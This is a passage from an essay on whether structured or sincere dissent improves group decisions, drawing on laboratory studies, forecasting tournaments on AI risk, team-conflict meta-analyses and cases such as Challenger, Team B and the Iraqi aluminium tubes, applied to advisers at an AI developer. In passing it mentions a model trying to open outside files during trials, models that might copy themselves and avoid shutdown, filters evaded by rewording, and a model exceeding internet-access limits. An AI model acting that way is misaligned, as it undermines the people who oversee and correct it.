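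It is less clear which method works better. In the 1986 study, dialectical inquiry produced the better assumptions. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found the reverse in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, which studied 25 groups working on a complex planning task, although the devil's advocacy groups took longer to finish. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), which used a business simulation, dialectical inquiry left companies in a better long-term position than either devil's advocacy or consensus. Participants also liked it best, unlike in the earlier experiments, so how much structured disagreement lowers satisfaction may depend on the task.

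That cost probably matters more inside a company than in a laboratory, because Ruth and Peter would have to carry out the decision together, while students can go home after the experiment. The economic models of dissent predict that an engineer will put less effort into a plan he dislikes, so a procedure that improves the plan but makes people less willing to accept it could lose part of its benefit.

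There is also some doubt that disagreement caused the gains. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) point out in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry add a structured procedure as well as an opposing view. The structure might be responsible for the gains, in which case a company could get the same benefit from a good checklist.

### Pretended and sincere dissent

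Che and Kartik suggested in their model that a devil's advocate might make colleagues work harder if they couldn't tell what he really thought. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested a similar idea in two studies published in 2001.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case, and learned from a first ballot that two others shared her preference for a low amount. In some groups, a fourth member, B, also agreed. In the rest, B argued for a high amount, either as B's own opinion or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The researchers had written all the arguments in advance, and B used the same words in both cases. Afterwards, each participant listed her thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted them, separating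 her own ideas from paraphrases of what she had read.

Participants who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for the view they already held. Sincere dissent did more to make people consider the question from several sides. Because the dissenter's words were the same in each case, the difference must have come from what participants believed about the dissenter.

In a second study, Nemeth and her colleagues varied what participants knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion. Participants knew that he agreed with the position he was defending, knew that he disagreed with it, or didn't know either way. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. Sincere dissent did better than all three versions, so hiding the advocate's opinion wasn't enough to make role-play work as well as sincere dissent.

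In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth argued that someone who truly disagrees stimulates other people's thinking, and that it is impossible to argue properly with someone who is pretending. She also said that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, so even a dissenter who is wrong can free others to say what they think.

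These results don't contradict the studies of assigned dissent, because Nemeth compared pretended objections with sincere ones, while the management researchers compared devil's advocates with consensus or expert advice. A devil's advocate could be more useful than no critic but less useful than a sincere one. The studies also measured different outcomes. Nemeth's compensation case had no correct answer, and her participants read prepared arguments instead of debating. Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues observe that more creative solutions are not necessarily better, and that reading a dissenting opinion may affect people differently from discussing it.

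A company that already has people like Ruth and Peter has little reason to assign someone to imitate one of them. Assigning the role might still protect the critic, since colleagues can treat his objections as part of the job and not as disloyalty. But in Nemeth's second study, a devil's advocate had less influence on others' thinking than a person who objected without being asked, even when everyone knew that the advocate believed what he was saying. If Peter presents his fear about the two file episodes as a formal exercise, he may be safer but less persuasive.

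### When each person has part of the answer

A group may also need disagreement to find out what its own members know. Psychologists study this with a task called a hidden profile, in which each member receives some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. The shared facts make a poor option look attractive, and the group can identify the best option only by combining its members' private facts.

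Groups often miss the best option when the relevant facts are divided among their members. In the original experiment by Stasser and Titus in 1985, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, compared with 18% when the researchers divided the facts between members. In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 studies of such tasks, covering more than 3,000 groups. They estimated that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the solution than groups with full information. Groups also did better when they mentioned more of the information that only one member had.

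Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help groups choose the right option. In some four-person groups, they gave all the members facts that favoured the same wrong option. In others, two members' facts favoured one wrong option and the other two members' facts favoured another. The groups whose facts favoured different options chose the right one 12% of the time, compared with 24% for the groups whose facts favoured the same option. But the facts did not reliably produce the intended preferences, so this was a poor test of disagreement.

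Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues designed a better one. They asked groups of three students to choose a pilot for an airline from four candidates, each with ten good or bad points of roughly equal importance. Candidate C was the best, but an individual member could hardly tell:

| Candidate | What each member sees | What the group knows in total |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and D (each) | 4 good points, 2 bad | 4 good points, 6 bad |
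| C | 3 good points, 3 bad | 7 good points, 3 bad |

Every member saw the same four good points about A, for example, but each saw a different two of its six bad points. In a pretest, 87% of students given all the information chose C, compared with 11% of those given only one member's share.

Participants in the main experiment studied their information, wrote down which candidate they preferred and handed back their sheets. The researchers then used those preferences to assign them to groups. With three attractive wrong candidates, all three members of a group could disagree without anyone preferring C, the correct one. An earlier experiment with three candidates and three members could not separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of having a member who was right, because whenever all three disagreed, one of them had to be right.

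| Preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose C | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, but nobody preferred C | 12 of 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred C | 26 of 42 | 62% |
| Every member had all the information | 19 of 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong at first. Groups succeeded about as often when one person disagreed with the other two (44%) as when all three disagreed (43%). Disagreeing groups talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for like-minded groups. Members of one like-minded group mentioned none of the information. They told one another whom they preferred, saw that they agreed and stopped. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues attribute the better decisions mainly to more thorough discussion,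 and partly to less bias towards facts that members already shared or that suited their preferences.

How much disagreement helps when no member is correct is uncertain. The difference between 7% and 26% is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.044), but its 95% range runs from roughly 3 to 35 percentage points. Even if those were the true rates, an experiment with this many groups would have only about an even chance of producing a significant result. A repeat could easily show a smaller effect or none.

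The effect of having one member who favoured C is larger and statistically stronger, but here the researchers could not assign people at random. They had to find participants who had picked C despite seeing only part of the evidence. These people may have been better judges or better at explaining themselves, which may account for some of the rise from 26% to 62%. Of the groups that disagreed without such a member, 74% still chose the wrong pilot.

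### How closely a split between departments fits

Policy and technical staff at an AI developer do hold different facts. Suppose a company can afford one new safeguard this quarter, either filters on biology questions or live monitoring of the model's actions. Everyone has read the same test summary, and each department knows a few more things from its own work. Here is how the arguments might be divided if all of them carried equal weight:

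| Safeguard | Everyone knows | Only policy staff know | Only technical staff know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 3 points for | 2 points against | 2 points against |
| Monitoring | 2 points against | 2 points for | 2 points for |

Policy staff might have heard that hospitals need exemptions from the filters and that a regulator would accept monitoring records as evidence. Technical staff might know that users can get past the filters by rewording a question and that monitoring caught a fault in an earlier test. Filters look better to each department, which knows of three points for them and two against, compared with two for monitoring and two against. The departments' combined information favors monitoring, with four points for it and two against, compared with three for filters and four against.

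Both departments would recommend filters, and their agreement would reassure the chief executive. In a hidden profile, agreement between advisers is therefore more dangerous than a split, because nobody has a reason to look beyond the summary. The experiment suggests that the departments would have been more likely to share what they knew if one of them had arrived with a different preference, even a mistaken one.

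The original dispute between Ruth and Peter fits the design less well. They read the same trial results and the same account of the two file episodes, but disagreed about what to compare them with and what could go wrong next. Exchanging facts alone can't settle that. A company would need to find out whether its advisers know different things or interpret the same things differently. It could start by asking each adviser to list the evidence behind a recommendation before they meet.

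The laboratory task also gives each member the same amount of private information and makes every fact equally important. At an AI developer, one log entry may matter more than ten other considerations, and technical staff may hold most of the facts about how a model behaves. Policy staff could then contribute more by asking questions that make their colleagues explain the results than by sharing facts. The student groups also had to decide unanimously, while a chief executive at OpenAI or Anthropic can decide after hearing only part of the discussion.

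### Sceptics and worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's experiment, published in March 2024, is the closest to a dispute between Ruth and Peter, because the participants could read the same evidence and still disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical about an AI catastrophe and 11 who were worried. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The worried participants were all experts, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism community.

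The groups worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. They read background material, argued on an online forum and met in pairs by video every two weeks. They summarised each other's views in these calls, then looked for "cruxes", meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median worried participant spent 31.

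Before and after the experiment, all participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation doesn't recover. The median sceptic moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release, so even this modest convergence was partly a response to the news.

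The groups seem to have understood each other, since by the end each could summarize the other's best arguments well. This is evidence against the hope that policy and technical staff would agree if they listened to each other, at least where they disagree as deeply as these groups did.

### What would change their minds

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median worried participant gave this a 25% chance, and the median sceptic 1%. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%, which would still leave most of the gap between them. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow a typical pair's disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

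Part of this weakness is arithmetic. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect a 50% chance of soon seeing evidence that would raise it to 1%, because that would already imply at least a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. She can give such evidence a chance of at most 10%. A confident sceptic will therefore expect most tests to change her estimate little, and a company that judges studies only by how much they would change her mind on average may underrate the ones that would surprise her.

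The groups also wanted different evidence. Worried participants cared most about progress in alignment research. Sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and about demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways, and gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. A company deciding which test to pay for might therefore need one experiment for Ruth and another for Peter, even on the same model.

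The most informative question for each side was whether particular experts had changed their minds. Sceptics would learn most if superforecasters had become more worried, and worried participants would learn most if well-known alignment researchers had become less worried. The institute thinks this is probably because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests that surprising evidence has appeared. If company staff are similar, a policy adviser who has spent a week with the test logs might do more to persuade other policy staff than showing them the logs would.

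Longer-term expectations explained more of the gap than expectations about what would happen by 2030. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the worried group. But they disagreed about when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%.

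The sceptics started their forecasts from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. It's hard to imagine a test of one AI model that would decide between these starting points.

The two groups sometimes agreed more about what to do than about how likely a disaster was. One sceptic argued that policy should be the same for a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies as for a 25% chance, because both are far too high. Two advisers who share that view could agree to build a safeguard without agreeing on how likely the disaster is. They would need a better estimate only when they had to divide money between that safeguard and another.

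The experiment has no comparison group of similar people who made forecasts for eight weeks without debating, so it can't show how much the debate changed anyone's mind. With 22 participants chosen because they disagreed strongly, it also can't show how ordinary colleagues would behave. No one will know before 2100 whether the small changes in the forecasts made them more accurate.

### Later evidence from forecasters

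The sceptics came from an earlier tournament in 2022, and some of its questions have since been resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. A chief executive could not have used these results to decide which group to trust, and averaging their forecasts would not have removed the error they shared.

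By 2026 superforecasters and experts gave similar forecasts about a danger less extreme than human extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of catastrophe forecasts that May and June, the median superforecaster put the chance of the smaller AI disaster by 2050 at 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the general public. Superforecasters and experts also both saw an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. These results suggest that a company could get similar advice from both groups about the next few decades. They don't show that the gap over human extinction has closed, because the survey asked different people about different events.

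No one seems to have published a similar collaboration between policy and technical staff at an AI developer, but there is some evidence from other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked on joint studies with their intellectual opponents. Around 34% said the work had changed beliefs, 24% said it had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One of them explained that the studies had shown when each side's intuition held.

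Ruth and Peter could aim for a result of that kind by agreeing to repeat the two file episodes in a properly built test environment and writing down beforehand what each expects to see. Ruth's explanation would gain support if the model stopped trying to open outside files, and Peter's would if it continued. They would learn something about this model, though they might still disagree about the next one.

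### From the laboratory to a release decision

Some of the participants were managers rather than students. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches to Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) studied rapidly promoted middle managers who worked on strategic planning, and *The Boundaries Extended* included experienced managers as well as undergraduates. Inexperience is therefore probably not the main reason to doubt that the results apply to executives.

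The tasks are a bigger problem. Schulz-Hardt's students were told that one candidate was clearly the best and told to find that person. An executive deciding whether to release a model has no such assurance, because both plans may be bad or the best one may not have been proposed. The assurance could have made the students search harder than a real committee would. If so, the experiment exaggerates how much information disagreement brings out. But the students also had to work from memory, whereas company staff can reread the documents. A real committee might therefore pool its facts more easily, with or without disagreement.

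The business cases used in some experiments have no known right answer, so researchers have to judge recommendations by a standard of their own. A thorough list of assumptions may score well even if the plan would fail. AI developers face the same difficulty, with much longer delays. If a company adds a safeguard and no disaster follows, it can't easily tell whether the safeguard worked or the danger was never there.

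People in a laboratory also have few of the usual reasons to stay quiet. The student sessions lasted about 100 minutes, and each participant got €9 and the chance to win a music voucher. No one could lose a job, a promotion or a research budget by disagreeing. After OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in 2026, its remaining safety staff had to consider such risks, whether or not the dismissals were justified. The experiments show what disagreement can do once people express it, but they give little evidence about whether people would express it to someone who controls their careers.

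A developer could test the idea on its own staff using past incidents at other companies, where the outcomes are known but most employees haven't studied the details. It could divide the documents that existed before each incident among small groups, some with members from one department and some with members from both, and record everyone's view before discussion. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between Schulz-Hardt's 7% and 26%, it would need about 59 groups of each kind, or roughly 350 people in groups of three. Counting the relevant facts each group mentions would probably require fewer groups, because it would detect improvement even in groups that reach the wrong answer.

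## Field studies and cases from banks, spaceflight and intelligence

Field studies cover people whose jobs and working relationships are at stake, and their results are less favourable to disagreement than those of laboratory experiments. Teams whose members report more conflict over their work tend to perform slightly worse, though this varies widely between teams. Evidence from banks better supports giving rank and independence to the people who warn about risk. Cases from spaceflight and intelligence show several ways expert dissent can fail, but they are a poor guide to how often it fails.

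### Conflict in working teams

Researchers distinguish task conflict (disagreement about the work itself) from relationship conflict (personal friction). By the late 1990s, many management scholars believed that task conflict could help a team and that only relationship conflict hurt it. *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction* (De Dreu and Weingart, 2003) tested this belief by pooling 30 studies. In most of them, team members answered questions such as how often people in their group disagreed about the work, and researchers compared the answers with a supervisor's rating or an objective measure of results.

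Teams with more task conflict or relationship conflict tended to perform worse. The average correlations were modest, at −0.23 for task conflict and −0.22 for relationship conflict, where 0 would mean no connection and −1 a perfect inverse one. If conflict and performance both follow bell curves, about 43% of teams with above-average task conflict would perform better than average, compared with 57% of the other teams.

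De Dreu and Weingart also found no support for the idea that task conflict helps most with difficult work. Its correlation with performance was close to zero in production teams (0.04) but negative in decision-making teams (−0.20) and project teams (−0.26). They suggested that a little disagreement makes people think harder, while more of it uses up attention that a complex task needs.

Two larger meta-analyses followed. De Wit, Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn published the first in 2012, covering 116 studies and 8,880 groups, and de Wit presented it again in *The paradox of intragroup conflict* (2013). *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, by Yuan, Yin and Sun, later extended the evidence to 268 samples. Both meta-analyses also included process conflict, or disagreement about how to organise the work and who should do what.

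| Meta-analysis | Studies or samples | Task conflict | Relationship conflict | Process conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Dreu and Weingart | 30 | −0.23 | −0.22 | Not included |
| de Wit | 116 | −0.01 | −0.16 | −0.15 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 268 | −0.09 | −0.28 | −0.33 |

The average effect of task conflict is therefore probably small and negative. But in de Wit's data, 90% of the true correlations were expected to fall between −0.38 and 0.36, so in some settings the teams that disagreed more did better.

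The best-supported explanation for this variation is that some arguments about the work come with personal hostility and others don't. De Dreu and Weingart found that the correlation between task conflict and performance was −0.10 in studies where task conflict and personal conflict were weakly related, and −0.35 in studies where they were strongly related. Both later meta-analyses found the same pattern. Trust may be part of the reason, since De Dreu and Weingart cite earlier research in which teams with more trust were better at keeping the two kinds of conflict apart.

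Evidence that senior teams handle disagreement better is mixed. De Wit found a correlation of 0.09 between task conflict and performance among top management teams, with a 95% range that included zero (−0.01 to 0.18), compared with −0.21 among lower-level teams. Task conflict also looked more helpful when researchers measured decision quality or financial results instead of overall performance. However, Yuan and colleagues found no noticeable difference between top management teams and others.

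Process conflict had the more negative average in the largest dataset. At an AI developer, it would include arguments over whether the red team belongs under policy, or which department should deal with chatbots that encourage self-harm. Yuan and colleagues also studied status conflict, meaning struggles over rank within a team, and found a correlation of −0.38. If Ruth and Peter's argument about biological weapons becomes one about whose department matters more, these results suggest the company has less to gain from it.

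All these studies are correlational, and people may argue more because their project is failing. De Dreu and Weingart thought that conflict and poor performance probably cause each other. Yuan and colleagues found a more negative link between task conflict and performance when team members rated their own performance, and when researchers measured conflict and performance at the same time. Both patterns would make sense if unhappy people tend to rate everything about their team badly.

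The field results also don't directly contradict the hidden-profile experiments, because the two measure different things. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues grouped students who preferred different candidates before they talked, while a workplace survey records the conflict that people noticed and remembered. A team that starts with three opinions and settles the matter in half an hour might report very little conflict.

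Nobody has identified the right amount of disagreement. If a little helps and a lot hurts, task conflict should look worse in samples that have more of it. De Wit found weak evidence of this. Yuan and colleagues found the opposite when they considered only the average level of conflict, and no clear effect once they accounted for other factors.

Disagreement may also harm a group in ways that performance measures do not capture. In de Wit's meta-analysis, task conflict correlated at −0.45 with trust and −0.31 with commitment to the group.

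### When several differences line up

Ruth and Peter's departments may differ in more than their views on risk. Suppose that most of the policy staff are former government officials in their forties who live in Washington, while most of the technical staff are researchers in their twenties who live in San Francisco. Almost any dispute would then put the same people on opposite sides. Bezrukova (2015) calls this kind of split a faultline. It forms when several attributes line up and divide a group into fairly uniform subgroups.

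Thatcher and Patel retracted their 2011 paper *Demographic Faultlines* after discovering errors that they believed might affect its conclusions, according to Retraction Watch's *Doing the right thing*. The paper had pooled 39 studies of 4,366 teams and reported that stronger faultlines increased both task and relationship conflict and reduced cohesion, satisfaction and performance. Other work still repeats its figures. Bezrukova, for example, quotes its correlation of −0.14 between faultlines and performance.

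Thatcher and Patel later worked with other researchers on a much larger analysis, *A meta-analytic integration of the faultlines literature* (Thatcher, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), which covered 168 studies and 24,953 teams. The researchers distinguished dormant faultlines, where members' attributes merely line up, from activated ones, where members see themselves as separate camps. Teams with dormant faultlines had more conflict, but the faultlines had no direct connection with performance or satisfaction. Teams with activated faultlines discussed information less thoroughly and performed worse. When the researchers held activation constant, teams with dormant faultlines discussed information more thoroughly.

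This result is more hopeful for a company with separate policy and technical departments, because it suggests the harm comes from people thinking of themselves as separate camps. Thatcher and colleagues also found that dormant faultlines were more strongly linked to activated ones when they followed demographic attributes. A split by profession alone may therefore be less dangerous than one that also follows age or sex.

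### Risk officers at American banks

A bank's risk office restrains colleagues who want to lend or trade, a job similar to that of an AI developer's safety advisers. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied whether strong and independent risk offices made large American bank holding companies (firms that own banks) safer. They collected details of each company's organisation by hand and combined them into an index. A company scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was among the five best-paid executives and earned a lot relative to the chief executive, and if the board's risk committee met often and had members with banking experience.

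In a 2010 draft covering the 74 largest listed companies, Ellul and Yerramilli looked at what the banks were doing just before the financial crisis. Banks with high scores in 2006 had less exposure to private mortgage-backed securities, the bonds at the centre of the crisis, and traded less in off-balance-sheet derivatives. During the crisis, banks that had scored well beforehand had fewer bad loans, better operating results, better share returns and lower tail risk, a measure of how much a bank's shares lose on its worst days. Ellul and Yerramilli also found that, from 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk and higher returns on assets in the next.

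The strong risk offices may have caused these results, or cautious banks may both hire powerful risk officers and avoid risky bonds. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this problem by comparing each bank with itself in other years, so an unchanging culture can't explain the finding. They also controlled for size, profitability, corporate governance and the chief executive's pay incentives, and tried to allow for banks that strengthen their risk controls in response to danger.

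A bank's attitude to risk can still change. A new chief executive who dislikes risk might promote the risk officer one year and sell the risky bonds the next. The index would then predict safety even if the risk officer had done nothing. No one assigned risk officers to banks at random, so the study is good evidence of a link but only suggestive evidence that the officers made banks safer.

Ellul and Yerramilli measured the standing of the risk office, but not how often it disagreed with the traders or whether its advice was right. Their results bear on whether Ruth or Peter is senior enough for an objection to affect a decision, particularly where leadership chooses its own advisory group. A bank can also learn sooner than an AI developer whether the arrangement worked, because bad loans appear in its accounts within a few years.

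### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that a freezing night would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between booster segments. They wanted the joints to be at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch.

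NASA's booster managers objected to this recommendation, and Thiokol's team left the conference call to talk privately. A senior executive told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives, including Lund, then approved the launch without asking the other engineers to vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and its seven crew members died.

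The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by William Rogers, found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about Thiokol's first recommendation or the engineers' continued opposition. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the call.

The engineers also hadn't presented their evidence in its strongest form. The charts they prepared in the hours before the call focused on flights with damaged O-rings. Damage had occurred on both cold and warm days, so the pattern looked inconclusive. The commission later added the flights without damage. O-rings were damaged on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 0.3% chance that the seven flights with damage included all four cold ones.

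NASA's engineers and managers also disagreed about the shuttle's overall safety. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, reported estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle that ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from management. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss by then was about 22% if the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was right, but about 0.025% if management's 1 in 100,000 was. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

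Diane Vaughan's 1996 sociological study of the Challenger launch decision showed that engineers at both Thiokol and NASA had accepted O-ring damage for years. Each safe return made them more comfortable with it, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. Until the evening before the launch, many of the people who opposed it had shared the assumption that the damage was acceptable with the people who approved it.

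### Team B

Leaders sometimes try to correct a suspected bias by commissioning a rival analysis. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, agreed to let outside experts read the agency's secret evidence on the Soviet Union and write competing assessments. The proposal came from the president's board of outside intelligence advisers, some of whom thought the agency was underestimating the Soviet threat. Separate panels studied air defences, missile accuracy and Soviet strategic aims. The name "Team B" usually refers to the panel on strategic aims. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, chaired that panel, and its members were known for their hard line on Moscow.

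Team B accused the agency's analysts of counting weapons while assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. In the panel's view, those leaders wanted military superiority and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war.

On many points, the panel's assumptions were worse than the ones it attacked. Its members expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. Anne Hessing Cahn, who studied their declassified report, put the real number at 235. The panel also found no evidence that the Soviet navy could detect submarines without using sound, and suggested this might mean the navy had already deployed a system that could. By that reasoning, the panel's view would be supported whether or not it found such a system.

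A Senate committee that reviewed the exercise in 1978 criticised the choice of members, who represented only one segment of opinion. The two sides were also unequal, since some fairly junior analysts had to debate prominent figures such as Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary.

Pipes defended Team B in a 1986 essay, arguing that its task was to present the best alternative case about Soviet aims, so a balanced membership would have defeated the purpose. He also maintained that Soviet military writers treated nuclear war as winnable and that the CIA had neglected their work. Warsaw Pact documents released after the Cold War give this some support, since they include plans for early and heavy use of nuclear weapons. They don't show that Soviet leaders wanted such a war or expected to come out of it well.

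A 1989 internal review found that since the mid-1970s the CIA had tended to overestimate how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. Where the agency's estimate was too high and Team B's was even higher, averaging the two would have made the estimate worse. An executive who appoints a rival panel because she suspects her staff of complacency takes the same risk, especially if everyone on the panel shares her suspicion.

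### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy about 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes. Analysts at the CIA thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. The government's leading centrifuge experts, at the Department of Energy, disagreed. They thought the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick for centrifuges, and pointed out that the dimensions matched those of artillery rockets Iraq already made.

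In October 2002, as Congress prepared to vote on war, the agencies had to state a joint position in a National Intelligence Estimate, which they wrote in about three weeks. Most judged that the tubes were for centrifuges and that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The document included the Department of Energy's objection about the tubes and a longer dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau, but neither changed the main judgement. The unclassified version mentioned that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that these included the government's best centrifuge experts.

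After the invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. The Senate intelligence committee in 2004 and a presidential commission in 2005 criticised the agencies' analysis.

The dissenters had less effect partly because they disagreed about how much their objection mattered. The State Department's analysts saw no convincing case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but the Department of Energy thought it was, based on evidence other than the tubes. A reader could therefore accept the Energy experts' technical point about the tubes and still conclude that Iraq was rebuilding the programme.

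Technical experts were also on both sides. The army's specialists on conventional weapons wrongly advised that the tubes were a poor fit for rockets, which made centrifuges look more likely. An official who trusted the technical staff would still have had to choose between two groups of them. Peter's objection at an AI developer could run into the same problem if the people who built the test environment insisted that it had worked properly.

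The agencies also judged, with much less disagreement, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but investigators found no stockpiles of either. Better treatment of the dissent about the tubes would not have corrected those errors.

### Alexander George's conditions

The political scientist Alexander George studied how American presidents took advice on foreign policy. In 1972 he proposed a system he called multiple advocacy, in which a leader hears well-prepared advocates argue for competing options before choosing. Unlike a devil's advocate, each advocate normally believes in the option and has staff to develop it. George did not expect disagreement within a government to produce good debate automatically, so he set three conditions for it.

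First, the advocates need to be fairly evenly matched in influence, competence, information, analytical support and skill at persuasion. Second, the leader has to take part in monitoring and regulating the debate. Third, people need enough time to answer one another.

George also wanted a "custodian" to oversee the process. This person would strengthen a side that lacked staff or information, find someone to argue for an option nobody was defending, and get independent assessments of doubtful claims. The custodian should not also be an advocate, because the other advisers would stop trusting someone who both oversaw the debate and argued for a side. The table compares George's conditions with the three cases.

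| Condition | Challenger | Team B | Aluminium tubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched advocates | The contractor's engineers had no vote in the final decision | Prominent outsiders faced some junior analysts | The best centrifuge experts were in the minority |
| Oversight of the debate | The officials with the final say did not know about the objection | No neutral referee corrected the imbalance | The CIA's director also led the whole intelligence community |
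| Time | One evening | A few months | About three weeks |

Team B had the most time and arguably the worst analysis, so meeting one condition is not enough. George drew his proposal from historical cases and did not show with a controlled comparison that leaders who follow it decide better. He accepted that it takes time and effort and would not suit every decision. The proposal could also lead to more leaks, since advisers who lose an argument may take it to the press.

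At an AI developer, the first condition would probably be the hardest to meet. Technical staff usually hold the logs and know how to read them, while policy staff may have more practice at persuading executives. A custodian could give Ruth an analyst to examine the raw data, and give Peter time and help to present his evidence, which Thiokol's engineers could also have used for their charts.

### Why famous cases mislead

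If Challenger had landed safely, there would have been no commission, and few people outside Thiokol would know that its engineers had objected to the launch. Investigators study failures, and witnesses remember warnings that came true more readily than those that did not.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. A company makes 200 risky decisions and goes ahead with all of them, even though its advisers object to 40.

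| | Advisers objected | Nobody objected |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm followed | 4 | 4 |
| No serious harm | 36 | 156 |

Harm followed 10% of the decisions that advisers opposed and 2.5% of the others, so the opposed decisions were four times as likely to do harm. But 36 of the 40 opposed decisions did no harm. Someone who investigated only the eight harmful decisions would miss those 36 and find that the company had ignored a warning in half the cases. Whether the company should have stopped all 40 depends on how much damage a delay would do and how bad the harm is.

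Overruled dissent seldom gets much attention when the project then succeeds. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam from its fuel tank might damage it, as foam had fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. Michael Griffin, the agency's administrator, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter in the International Space Station. Discovery returned safely, but that does not prove Griffin was right, because a flight with a 1 in 50 chance of disaster would still have a 98% chance of returning safely.

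Successful dissent is even harder to study, because nobody sees what would have happened if the company had gone ahead. Some of the best advice in any organisation therefore probably looks like an unnecessary delay in retrospect. Anthropic's ten-day delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, may or may not have prevented anything.

The same bias affects the evidence about AI developers. Outsiders know about the two OpenAI employees who asked for closer monitoring in 2026 largely because the Hugging Face breach made their emails newsworthy. The bank study is less prone to this bias because it covered the largest listed companies whether or not they got into trouble.

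A developer could keep a better record by writing down every serious objection to a release or training run, including those it accepts, along with the adviser's estimate of the chance of harm. Catastrophes are too rare to test such estimates, so the advisers would also have to predict smaller events, such as a model getting past the limits on its internet access. After a few dozen entries, the developer could check whether those events had happened more often when someone objected, and whether Ruth's or Peter's warnings had been more accurate.
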